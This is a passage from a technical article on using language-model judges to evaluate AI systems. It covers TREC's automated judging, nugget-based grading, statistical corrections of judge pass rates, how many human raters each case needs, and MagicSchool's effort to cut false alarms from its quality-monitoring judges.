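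TREC now also tests automated judges. *TREC Auto Judge* points out that each track had picked its own judge, with little evidence that it was the best one. In a pilot, TREC Auto-Judge invited teams to judge runs from four of the 2025 tracks and compared their rankings with the official ones. TREC's *Call for Participation* lists AutoJudge as a new track for 2026. Teams judge the runs before the official human assessments are available, and the organisers then rank the judges against those assessments.

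Human assessors thus keep final authority for now. In its call for 2027 tracks, TREC describes automatic assessment as a research topic, not yet accepted practice. Organisers may propose it, but they must explain how they will validate it, and a high correlation with past TREC rankings is not enough. This condition is sensible given the circularity problem, because a judge can agree with people about old systems but fail on new ones that contain a model similar to the judge.

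### People choose the facts and the model looks for them

Laura Dietz, Clarke's co-author, argues for a different division of labour in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*. She rejects two common arrangements. In the first, people asked to correct a judge's scores may simply approve them, which she calls the rubber-stamp effect. In the second, people grade long answers alone against a complex rubric and have to compress many considerations into one number, which is hard to produce and interpret. She calls this black-box labelling. Both terms come from *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), in which Dietz and colleagues list ways evaluation with language models can fail.

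Her third arrangement resembles HealthBench's. Experts decide which pieces of information, called nuggets, a good answer must contain, and a model checks for each one. The method is more than 20 years old, but language models have made the checking much cheaper.

The 2025 RAG track used nuggets to grade written answers. One narrative was a question about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay and the business side. Its nuggets included three that the track's overview marks as vital: that athletes' pay is unequal and controversial, that events such as the Olympics foster national pride, and that business interests shape pay and management. One answer fully supported only the first and partly supported the other two. The track's main measure gives no credit for partial support, so the answer scores 1/3 on these three nuggets.

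This lets the experts decide what matters without being influenced by a judge's score. It also narrows the model's task, because the experts have already defined a good answer. The model can then use the list to grade new systems without the experts having to read every answer.

The track's results give some support for having people choose the nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues compared a fully manual procedure with three that used models. The ranking by vital nuggets was furthest from the manual one when models did everything. It was closer when people judged which documents were relevant, and closest when people also edited the nuggets and left only the matching to a model. Agreement with the manual procedure didn't improve as steadily on a second measure, the share of a narrative's parts that an answer covered.

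But even in matching, the model was readier than the assessors to accept that a nugget was present. The overview gives scores for 20 runs under both human and model matching, with the same edited nuggets. All 20 scored higher with model matching, and their average rose from 0.25 to 0.34. The top two also changed places. The group RMIT-IR led ncsu-las by 0.39 to 0.37 with human matching but trailed by 0.48 to 0.50 with model matching. Both gaps are small, so the change of winner may be due to chance, but the increase in all 20 scores almost certainly isn't.

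The nuggets in this track also differed somewhat from what Dietz recommends. Models drafted them and NIST assessors edited the drafts, so the assessors may have been slow to notice what the models had left out. Dietz wants experts to take the initiative instead. She has a stake in this method because she is developing tools for it, and its benefits over editing a draft still need testing.

Nuggets also change the ceiling but don't remove it, because an answer gets no credit for an important fact that isn't on the list. Because of criteria drift, experts may notice such gaps only after reading real answers. A measure that only counts nuggets also misses false statements elsewhere in the answer, so the track separately checked whether the cited documents supported each sentence. Developers can also have a model guess the likely nuggets and pack them into every answer. If the same model writes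 the answers and matches them to nuggets, the evaluation becomes circular again, though less so.

### When the model's labels are better

All these arguments treat careful human judgments as the standard, but many benchmarks have much poorer labels than TREC. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) tested a model's labels against fresh human grades. They studied rerankers, which reorder a search engine's first results. Their main benchmark, NanoBEIR, marks documents only as relevant or not, and many relevant documents have no label.

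Their method combines two kinds of judgment. A model compares documents ten at a time, which gives a detailed order within each query. But the winner for a query with no good documents may be worse than the tenth-best document for another, so these scores can't be compared across queries. The model therefore also answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, from whether its topic is related to the query to whether it treats the topic in depth. A statistical method from educational testing, item response theory, then puts all the documents on a common scale. It estimates the probability that a document passes a criterion as 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where

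*x* = sharpness × (stretch × comparison score + shift − difficulty)

The criterion's difficulty and sharpness are the same for every query. Each query has its own stretch and shift, which adjust its comparison scores to fit the yes-or-no answers. The stretch is always positive, so the adjustment doesn't change the order of scores within a query.

Forty-six paid annotators, each with a degree in the subject, gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents without seeing any labels or scores. When the annotators found one document useful and another not, the new scores ranked the useful one higher 91.0% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the benchmark's own labels, counting ties as half. Ties explain part of the gap, because two documents often have the same yes-or-no label. But the benchmark's labels were also often wrong by the annotators' standard. The annotators judged 27.8% of the documents without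 a positive label to be useful, and 37.5% of the documents with a positive label to be not useful.

The new labels were also better for choosing between rerankers. In 185 comparisons, exactly one of the two sets of labels matched the majority preference of annotators. It was the new set in 72.4% of them, where chance would give about 53%. The new labels were least reliable when rerankers were close. People agreed with the result 96.8% of the time when the gap was at least 0.20, but only 47.2% of the time when it was below 0.02, which is no better than a coin flip.

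The study also checks for circularity. The company ZeroEntropy trains its rerankers on the preferences of language models, and two of these rerankers rose from 14th and 13th place to first and second under the new labels, as one would expect if the judge were biased. But in 66 comparisons where the new labels favoured a ZeroEntropy reranker and the old labels favoured its rival, the annotators preferred ZeroEntropy's in 78.8%. Most of the rise therefore seems to reflect real quality.

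NIST's own grades from 2019 and 2020 partly support the new labels. Across both years, NIST's grades show statistically significant differences within 51 pairs of rerankers, and the new labels favor the same reranker in every pair. But NIST's grades rank one of the ZeroEntropy rerankers much lower than the new labels do, at 14th of 18 systems in one year and ninth in the other, although it was not significantly behind the leader in either year. NIST had never graded some of the passages this reranker returned, and ungraded passages count as irrelevant.

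The annotators answered questions that resembled the model's five criteria, which probably favoured the new labels. Both the questions and the criteria measured whether a document seemed relevant, not whether it was true. Cohere, which employed the researchers and paid for the study, sells two of the 14 rerankers. Despite these reservations, the gap between 91.0% and 65.1% is large enough to justify replacing sparse yes-or-no labels like NanoBEIR's. The case for replacing NIST's assessors is much weaker, because the study used their grades as a standard and did not test whether the model's were better.

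## Statistical correction: a human sample governs the reported score

A lenient model judge inflates a published pass rate, even though it can still rank search systems correctly if it is equally lenient toward all of them. Statistical correction aims to remove this bias by giving a small human-labelled sample final authority over the published score, without changing the judge's individual verdicts.

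### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. An output can get a pass from the judge in two ways. It may deserve to pass, and the judge passes a share of such outputs equal to its sensitivity. Or it may deserve to fail, and the judge passes a share of those equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two gives

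judge's pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier table of 200 labelled cases, the judge had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 60%. Suppose the team then changes its product and the judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs from the new version. The true pass rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.533, or about 56%.

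The correction is large, even though the judge agreed with people 85% of the time, because the judge passes 40% of bad outputs. A system that never gave a good reply would still score 40%, while a perfect system would score 93.3%. The judge therefore overrates any system whose true pass rate is below about 86% and underrates any system above that. It also understates progress, since a real gain of 10 points raises the judge's score by only 5.3.

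The formula divides by zero when a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. Such a judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its pass rate carries no information about quality. A sample can also produce an impossible answer. If the judge in the example passed only 35% of the outputs, the corrected rate would be negative, and Lee and colleagues would report zero.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

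The corrected score depends on three estimates, and each adds some error. Write P for the judge's pass rate on *n* outputs, T for the corrected pass rate, S₁ for the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ human-passed cases, and S₀ for the specificity measured on *m*₀ human-failed cases. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

[P(1 − P)/*n* + (1 − T)² × S₀(1 − S₀)/*m*₀ + T² × S₁(1 − S₁)/*m*₁] / (S₀ + S₁ − 1)²

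In the example, the 50 human-failed cases contribute about 85% of the variance, the 150 human-passed cases about 13%, and the 10,000 judge verdicts about 2%. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 67%. Grading another million outputs with the judge would not noticeably narrow this interval.

More labelled failures would help more than extra passes. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind and then dividing the remaining labels so that

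*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/P − 1) × √[(1 − S₀) / (1 − S₁)]

Here the ratio is 0.43 × 2.45, or about 1.05. The team should therefore have labelled roughly 100 failures and 100 passes, which would have cut the margin of error from 12 points to just under 10. With the original mix of three passes to each failure, it would have needed about 315 labels to reach the same margin. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, which this one isn't, but the exact best split (about 120 failures and 80 passes) would reduce the margin by only another 0.2 points.

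Failures can't be identified until someone has graded the outputs. If the team labels only the outputs that the judge failed, the judge's specificity will appear to be 100%, because every bad output in that sample is one the judge caught. It is safer to take failures from the case registry or from a weaker version of the product, provided that the judge treats those failures like the new ones.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 21 different true pass rates. Intervals around the raw judge score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. With a tenth of the votes for calibration and GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction removed nearly all the average error in six models' win rates. But the intervals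 were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The team could also ignore the judge and have people grade 200 outputs from the new version. In the example, that would give a margin of about 7 points, compared with 12 for the corrected score. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction does better than human grading alone only if both exceed about 85%. Even at 90%, it does better only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. In a 2026 conference poster, Lee and colleagues show that none of the judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to meet this condition, although stronger judges came closer.

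The best reason to use this correction is therefore that it can reuse old labels. The 200 cases in the example came from the previous version of the product, and people passed 75% of them. The formula still works if the new version has a different pass rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People grade a random sample of the same outputs that the judge graded, and the team calculates

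corrected score = judge's average over all outputs + (human average − judge's average) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 outputs. On a random sample of 200 of those outputs, people pass 52% and the judge passes 61%. The corrected score is 0.60 + (0.52 − 0.61) = 0.51.

The judge's verdicts help show whether the human-labeled sample was typical of the whole run. People passed 52% of the sample. The judge passed 61% of the sample and 60% of the whole run, which suggests that the sample was slightly easy, so the method lowers the human figure to 51%. Labelers must not see the judge's verdicts before labeling, because the verdicts could pull their labels toward the judge's. If this anchoring halved the gap between the judge's and the labelers' pass rates from 9 points to 4.5, the corrected score would be 55.5%.

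The margin of error depends mostly on how much the human-minus-judge gap varies from case to case. If people and the judge nearly always agree, most of the gaps are zero and a small sample is enough. A tuned version, known as PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge's verdicts. The best value depends on how closely those verdicts track the human ones. The table assumes that, in the sample of 200, only the judge passed 24 cases and only people passed 6, which makes the best λ about 0.71.

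| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| Human sample alone | 52% | ±6.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 51% | ±7.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 51% | ±5.3 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 51% | ±4.9 points |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin covers only the sampling error from drawing the 10,000 outputs, not the judge's bias. A team that published 60% ± 1 would therefore be reporting a wrong score despite the small margin.

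### Comparing the two corrections

The order in the table has a theoretical basis. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a large random sample, prediction-powered inference never has a higher variance than the sensitivity-specificity correction, and that the two variances are equal only when the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail grades, tuned prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve. The sensitivity-specificity correction does worse because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which magnifies every error in the estimates.

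In simulations with a poor judge, which was right on 60% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones, the sensitivity-specificity intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned version. The tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference.

Chen and colleagues then used Chatbot Arena votes on three matchups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the votes in each matchup as the human sample. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the sensitivity-specificity correction, too wide to be useful on a scale of 0 to 100. They were 35 to 44 points wide with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version.

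Even in the best of these results, the judges saved no human work. Each sample contained only 41 to 49 votes, and averaging that many votes would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. In theory the tuned version can't do worse than the human sample alone, so the small excess in width presumably comes from how the intervals were calculated with so few labels. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

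### When the judge's errors depend on the system

Chen and colleagues' ranking of the methods assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the outputs being scored. Old labels break this assumption, and prediction-powered inference can then give the wrong answer. On the 200 old cases, people passed 75% and the judge passed 80%, a gap of 5 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 5 points from the judge's 70% pass rate on the new version and gives 65%, while the sensitivity-specificity formula gives 56%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, 56% is right. The new version produces more bad outputs, so a lenient judge passes more of them by mistake, and the gap grows beyond 5 points.

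Lee and colleagues showed this in a simulation. They kept the true pass rate of the test outputs at 50% and varied the pass rate of the labelled cases from 25% to 75%. Only the sensitivity-specificity correction stayed unbiased throughout. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

Neither method works with labels from another system if the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. Suppose systems A and B both have a true pass rate of 60%. The judge has a sensitivity of 93.3% for both, but a specificity of 60% for A and only 40% for B, whose bad replies are more fluent. It passes 72% of A's outputs and 80% of B's. If the team corrects both scores with the sensitivity and specificity measured on A, it gets the correct 60% for A but 75% for B. The correction widens the gap between the systems from 8 percentage points to 15, although their true pass rates are equal. Prediction-powered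 inference with A's labels would also overestimate B's pass rate, at 68%.

Real judges may well behave like this. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini had a specificity of 74% when it compared Claude with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 44% when it compared Claude with Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on only about 25 votes, so part of the difference may be due to chance. In the tutor study, GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies.

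A judge's high agreement with human labels does little to prevent errors in its scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without a correction, its scores are certain to put two systems in the right order only if their true pass rates differ by more than 30 points. Even with 99% agreement, the right order is guaranteed only if the rates differ by more than two points.

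The dependable remedy is to have humans label a fresh sample of each system's outputs and use those labels to correct that system's score. Prediction-powered inference is then unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. But comparing ten systems at 200 labels each takes 2,000 labels.

Dividing the outputs into groups is cheaper. Lee and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group's score and averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a similar extension for judges whose accuracy is uneven. Grouping by length helps when length explains why the judge is more lenient toward system B. But grouping doesn't correct for differences the team hasn't thought of, and it leaves fewer labels for each group.

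### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much human labelling any such correction can save. Their measure is how many ordinary human labels each label is worth once the judge has helped. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with the human ones, this factor is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's verdicts account for. A very large number of judge verdicts can remove the uncertainty that comes from that share, but adding more of them soon stops helping because only human labels can reduce the rest.

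The main theorem applies when the judge's rate of agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's true pass rate. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones then can't exceed one half, so adding the judge makes each human label worth at most two labels used alone. The theorem covers pass-or-fail grades, random samples, and estimation methods that are correct on average.

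For example, if a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and the judge makes 100 mistakes, then at best the judge flags all the bad outputs and 100 good ones, so half its flags are false alarms. The squared correlation is 0.44, and 100 human labels used with the judge give the same precision as 180 without it. If some of the judge's mistakes are missed failures, the correlation is lower. As failures become rarer, and the judge makes as many mistakes as there are failures, the best possible squared correlation approaches one half but never exceeds it.

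This limit may not apply when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes half as many, each label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. This may be the case when a team uses one of the strongest models to judge a small, cheap chatbot, or when the judge has an easier task than the system, for instance because it can see a reference answer or run the code.

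These figures are ceilings, and actual savings are often much smaller. In the example with a corrected score of 51%, the judge was wrong on 15% of the sample and the system failed almost half the time, which allows a factor of about 6.5, but the tuned method achieved 2.0. In the 200-case table, where the judge had the same 85% agreement, the factor could be at most 1.5. Agreement alone doesn't guarantee any savings, because a judge may fail as many outputs as the human labelers do, but different ones.

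Dorner and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, each human label used with a judge was worth less than two labels used alone, unless one of the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge of chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some models but stayed below it. Letting a judge report a probability instead of a verdict helped a little, raising the factor slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for a stronger model. The models are old, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the system it judges, so it still applies when teams use newer judges to test newer systems.

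The theorem assumes that cases are chosen for labeling at random, so choosing them selectively may save more labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method for checking that an updated model is no worse than its predecessor. People label only cases where the two versions differ, since neither can be ahead where they agree. A judge can prioritize the most suspicious of these cases, but each must keep some minimum chance of selection, and the method must decide whether to request a label before anyone sees it. Under these conditions, a biased judge can waste labels but can't invalidate the result. The comparison is narrower than an estimate of the overall pass rate, and the team must run both versions on every case.

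### When two labels are both defensible

All these methods pull the score toward the human average, so they are only as good as the human labels. Some outputs have no single right label, but the rater has to pick one anyway. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this problem rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer, from a response set, where the rater marks every reasonable answer.

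When raters must choose one label, the label doesn't show how they decided unclear cases. Suppose 40 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless and 20 could reasonably go either way. When the raters have to choose, they call the 20 unclear comments harmless.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| 40 clearly toxic comments | Gets all 40 right | Misses 10 |
| 40 clearly harmless comments | Gets all 40 right | Gets all 40 right |
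| 20 unclear comments | Calls them toxic | Calls them harmless |
| Agreement with forced choices | 80% | 90% |
| Verdicts that people consider reasonable | 100% | 90% |

A team that relies on forced choices will select judge Y over judge X only because Y breaks ties the way people do, even though Y misses a quarter of the clearly toxic comments and X never gives an unreasonable verdict.

Guerdan and colleagues found that this can happen with real models. They had five commercial models rate the toxicity of comments from Civil Comments, a dataset of online discussions. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. This result comes from one dataset and one contested quality, so the loss could be much smaller for a criterion such as whether a reply states the refund amount.

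They also warn that prediction-powered inference inherits the problem. In the invented example, judge X labels 60% of the comments toxic and people label 40% toxic. The correction would lower X's figure to 40% and, with enough human labels, give it a very small margin of error. But the 20-point gap depends on how people break ties. If the instructions had told them to choose "toxic" when in doubt, the corrected figure would have been 60%.

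A team can find out how much this matters by letting raters mark both answers, or by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both seem reasonable. It then has to decide how many people must find a comment toxic before it counts as toxic. Guerdan and colleagues treat this threshold as a policy decision. A platform that removes posts automatically might set it high, while one that sends posts to a moderator could set it lower. The team could also report both figures, 40% and 60%, and say that the difference consists of unclear cases.

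### How many people should grade each case

A team needs several labels for a case to see how divided people are about it, but each extra label leaves less money for other cases. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises a study of this tradeoff by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The study found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable comparisons often need more than ten.

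In the full paper, *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) built a simulator and fitted it to real datasets, including social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. The simulator generates answers from a human crowd and two models. One model answers exactly as the crowd does, and the other has some noise added, so the first is better by design. The researchers varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably a statistical test could tell the models apart.

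The best division of labels between items and raters depended on the measure. Adding items helps more than adding raters if a model only has to match the most common human answer, but adding raters helps more if it has to match the full spread of opinion. A comment that six out of ten people call toxic gets the same majority label as one that nine out of ten call toxic, but the second is much less contested, and a few ratings aren't enough to reliably tell them apart. With the right measure and division, about 1,000 labels in total were enough for every dataset.

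This doesn't mean every team calibrating a judge should hire ten raters per case. The study tests which of two models is closer to people, not how large a sample is needed to correct a pass rate. Its simulated models also give many answers to each item, as a crowd would, while most judges return one verdict. To estimate an average, it is better to spread the labels over more outputs. Suppose everyone would pass the same half of a system's outputs and fail the same tenth, and people are evenly split on the rest. One label on each of 1,000 outputs gives the average pass rate with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Ten labels on each of 100 outputs give a margin of 6.8 points, but they also show which outputs divide people.

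Other studies fit this distinction. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies ranking systems by human ratings gave consistently more stable rankings with one rating per document than with two ratings for each of half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026), which also keeps individual opinions separate, reports that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures.

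Raters also have personal habits, such as strictness, that carry over from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits and found that the best number of raters for the chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100 on one measure. A team with 200 labels is therefore better off spreading the work over several people. If one strict person labels the whole sample, their strictness biases the corrected score, and the margin of error won't show it.

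The team also has to decide whether the pass rate means the share of individual labels that are passes or the share of outputs that a majority of people would pass. If 60% of people would pass each output, the first is 60% and the second is 100%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so collecting more labels won't remove the difference.

### One case and a wrong standard

Correction with a sound human sample can settle the average, but it can't identify which verdicts were wrong. In the first example, the judge passed 7,000 of the 10,000 outputs, and the corrected pass rate was 56%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity imply that about 1,750 of its passes and 375 of its fails were mistakes. A customer who received one of the 7,000 passed replies learns only that about a quarter of them were bad. If the customer complains, or if a single dangerous reply would stop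 a release, someone has to read that reply. A developer who wants to fix the failures also needs to know which replies failed.

The correction can't detect a faulty standard either. If the labelers apply the old rule against medical advice and fail every reply that sends a patient to a doctor, a judge that rightly allows referrals will look too lenient, and the correction will lower its score. Applied to FrontierMath, it would have reproduced the wrong scores that came from the faulty answer keys.

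Careless mistakes in human labels are enough to make a perfect judge's corrected score wrong. Suppose a judge correctly grades 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are good. People mislabel 5% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones, so they fail 45 good outputs and pass 5 bad ones. They fail 140 outputs in total, and the judge fails only 95 of these, so its specificity appears to be 68%. The formula then changes the judge's correct score of 90% to 86%, the share that people passed. Collecting more labels of the same quality would only narrow the uncertainty around 86%.

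## After calibration: MagicSchool's monitors and the upkeep of labelled cases

Statistical correction gives a team an accurate pass rate for one batch of outputs. Once a product is in use, new outputs arrive every day, almost none with a human label, and the team mostly needs to know which ones to read. MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses 21 model judges to select those outputs. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed that system and how the company responded.

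### When nearly every alarm is false

Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as ignoring a student's distress, praising too much, getting a fact wrong or breaking off mid-reply. It returns a pass or a fail with a written reason. A fail flags the reply for an analyst, who may recommend a change to the product. It doesn't block the reply, because a separate system moderates conversations in real time.

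Over six months, the judges failed about 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations. MagicSchool had a second model re-examine every failure, and it did not confirm 94% of them. The second model may have missed some real failures, but analysts were spending much of their time on replies that needed no change. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to investigate to confirm that only the judge had changed.

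Even a good judge can cause this. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a certain fault, and the judge catches every faulty reply but wrongly fails 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 100 bad ones and 999 good ones, so only about 9% of its flags are right. If 21 such judges made independent mistakes, about 19% of faultless replies would get at least one flag.

### Three changes to the judges

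MagicSchool first replaced single verdicts with repeated runs. The same model applies the same rubric up to five times, and a reply fails only if all five runs fail it. The process stops as soon as one run passes the reply, so most replies still need only one call. If an early run fails a reply and a later one passes it, the system records the disagreement but keeps the reply out of the main queue.

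The team also chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 did best on structural and mathematical checks. One judge uses the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

Finally, the team made most of the rubrics less strict. Ten now require an unambiguous failure, six require the failure to dominate the reply, and eleven tell the judge to assess the reply as a whole instead of failing it on any one item in a checklist. For example, the old rubric on praise failed any reply with three or more praising phrases close together, including warm but useful feedback. The new one fails a reply only if the praise crowds out the teaching, and the judge needs at least five praising phrases as evidence.

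The team didn't test the three changes separately, but its records suggest the rubrics mattered most. For three of the judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%, so the model usually repeated its verdict. The readability judge still runs once, and its flag rate fell from 11.3% to zero.

### What the two test sets measured

To count flags, the team used language models to generate 2,482 difficult prompts for its 12 main products and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer them. Nobody had labelled the replies in advance, so people checked the flags afterwards, partly with fixed rules.

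| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |
| Flags from all judges | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False alarms fell by 99%. The published flag rates imply that the judges for shallow answers and AI-style writing produced about three-fifths of the original flags, so fixing those two alone would have achieved much of the reduction.

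The rise in confirmed failures is less certain. The fixed rules dismissed many of the old flags, while people read all 88 new ones, so the first check may have missed some real failures. But even if the old judges had flagged all 43 failures found later, their precision would have been only 1.1%. The softer rubrics also changed what counts as a failure. Flagging a reply for three praising phrases may have been correct under the old rule but a false alarm under the new one.

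The 48.9% also depends heavily on two simple checks, one for malformed replies and one for truncated replies. These two judges raised 30 of the 88 flags, and all 30 were right. Of the 58 flags the other judges raised, only 13 (22%) were right.

The second test set contains 570 egregious failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge. In one, a student discloses thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the reply comments only on the writing. After the changes, every judge caught all of its cases, which was an improvement for eight of them. The judge for mathematical errors had previously caught 73%. For a judge with 12 cases, a perfect result is compatible with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%.

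This 100% was partly a result of how the team selected settings and cases. For its most critical judges, the team rejected any setting that missed even one egregious case. It also kept a case in the set only if several language models agreed with the human reviewers that the reply was a failure. A serious failure that models tend to miss could therefore never have entered the set.

### The failures nobody reads

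Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases they report, so the low flag rates may not hold on new cases. They also didn't measure how often the judges miss moderate failures. After the changes, 2,410 replies had no flag. If people read 200 of these at random and found no failures, up to about 1.9% of all the unflagged replies could still be failures. That would be about 45 replies, about as many as the judges' 43 confirmed flags.

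Requiring every run to return a fail verdict makes moderate failures harder to catch. If each run catches an obvious failure 99% of the time, five independent runs will all catch it 95% of the time. If each run catches a subtler failure 80% of the time, all five will catch it only 33% of the time. Another 47% of these subtler failures would produce split verdicts, and 20% would pass on the first run and leave no trace. Repeated runs of one model aren't independent, so the actual loss is probably smaller, but it can't be measured with the egregious set.

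Analysts make the final decision on whether a flag justifies a change to the product. People also have final authority over the judges' settings. In one of the 2,482 cases, a student showed several signs of distress during schoolwork, and the reply ignored them. Human reviewers marked the reply as a failure, and the team rejected candidate judges that had passed it. But when the first run passes a live reply, the judge's verdict is final unless a user complains.

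That is a reasonable trade-off for a queue that guides product changes, given that a separate system handles urgent cases. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. A low-effort improvement would be for analysts to read a small random sample of the split verdicts and of the first-run passes each week.

### From a complaint to a stored case

A disagreement found after release is useful later only if the team records it in enough detail. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer the money will arrive shortly, the judge passes the reply, and the customer writes back to ask how much and when.

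Complaints are only one way to find such cases. Netflix uses model judges to check short messages that explain why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 messages, including some that the judge rejected. Viewers never see rejected messages, so no complaint could reveal that the judge was too strict. At least three people rate each message, and the majority verdict becomes its label.

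The next step is a blind review. At Meta, whose AI agents answer customers on behalf of businesses, a person labels the sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) explains that disagreements go to a stronger reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. More experienced annotators check a sample of these decisions. The team should also keep the blind label, because the judge's explanation may sway the stronger reviewer.

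The reviewer then looks for the cause. Meta sends a wrong label back to the person who made it, an unclear guideline to whoever maintains the guidelines, and a wrong verdict to the judge's developers. Langfuse, a platform for testing language-model products, gives an example of an unclear guideline in which a judge must decide whether a support conversation was escalated to a human. The customer threatens to email the chief executive and turns down the agent's offer to escalate the complaint internally. The judge's prompt counts contacting a human directly as escalation in one line but excludes refusing a transfer in another. Someone has to decide which line takes precedence before anyone can call either verdict wrong.

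In the refund case, the product's owner might decide that a clear explanation must include the amount and the date. The registry would then hold a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's request and the refund policy the agent looked up |
| Output | The agent's reply and the steps it took |
| Judge's verdict and reason | Pass, because the reply confirms the refund |
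| Human verdict and reason | Fail, because the reply gives neither amount nor date |
| Assertion version | Version 3, which only asks for a clear explanation |
| Judge version | Model, prompt version and settings |
| How the case was found | Customer complaint |
| Decision | Criterion unclear; version 4 requires amount and date; label under version 4 is fail |
| Permitted use | Regression test only |

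The last three fields are easy to leave out, but the team will need them later. If the source of a case isn't recorded, nobody can tell whether the case belongs in an estimate of how the judge performs on ordinary traffic. The next reviewer may also reopen the same argument if the decision is missing.

### Correcting a label or changing the rule

If the reviewer had overlooked the amount and the date in the reply, the team would correct that one label and leave the assertion at version 3. It could then recalculate every earlier agreement figure that included the case. It should keep the old label in the record, because a reviewer who often makes such mistakes may need training.

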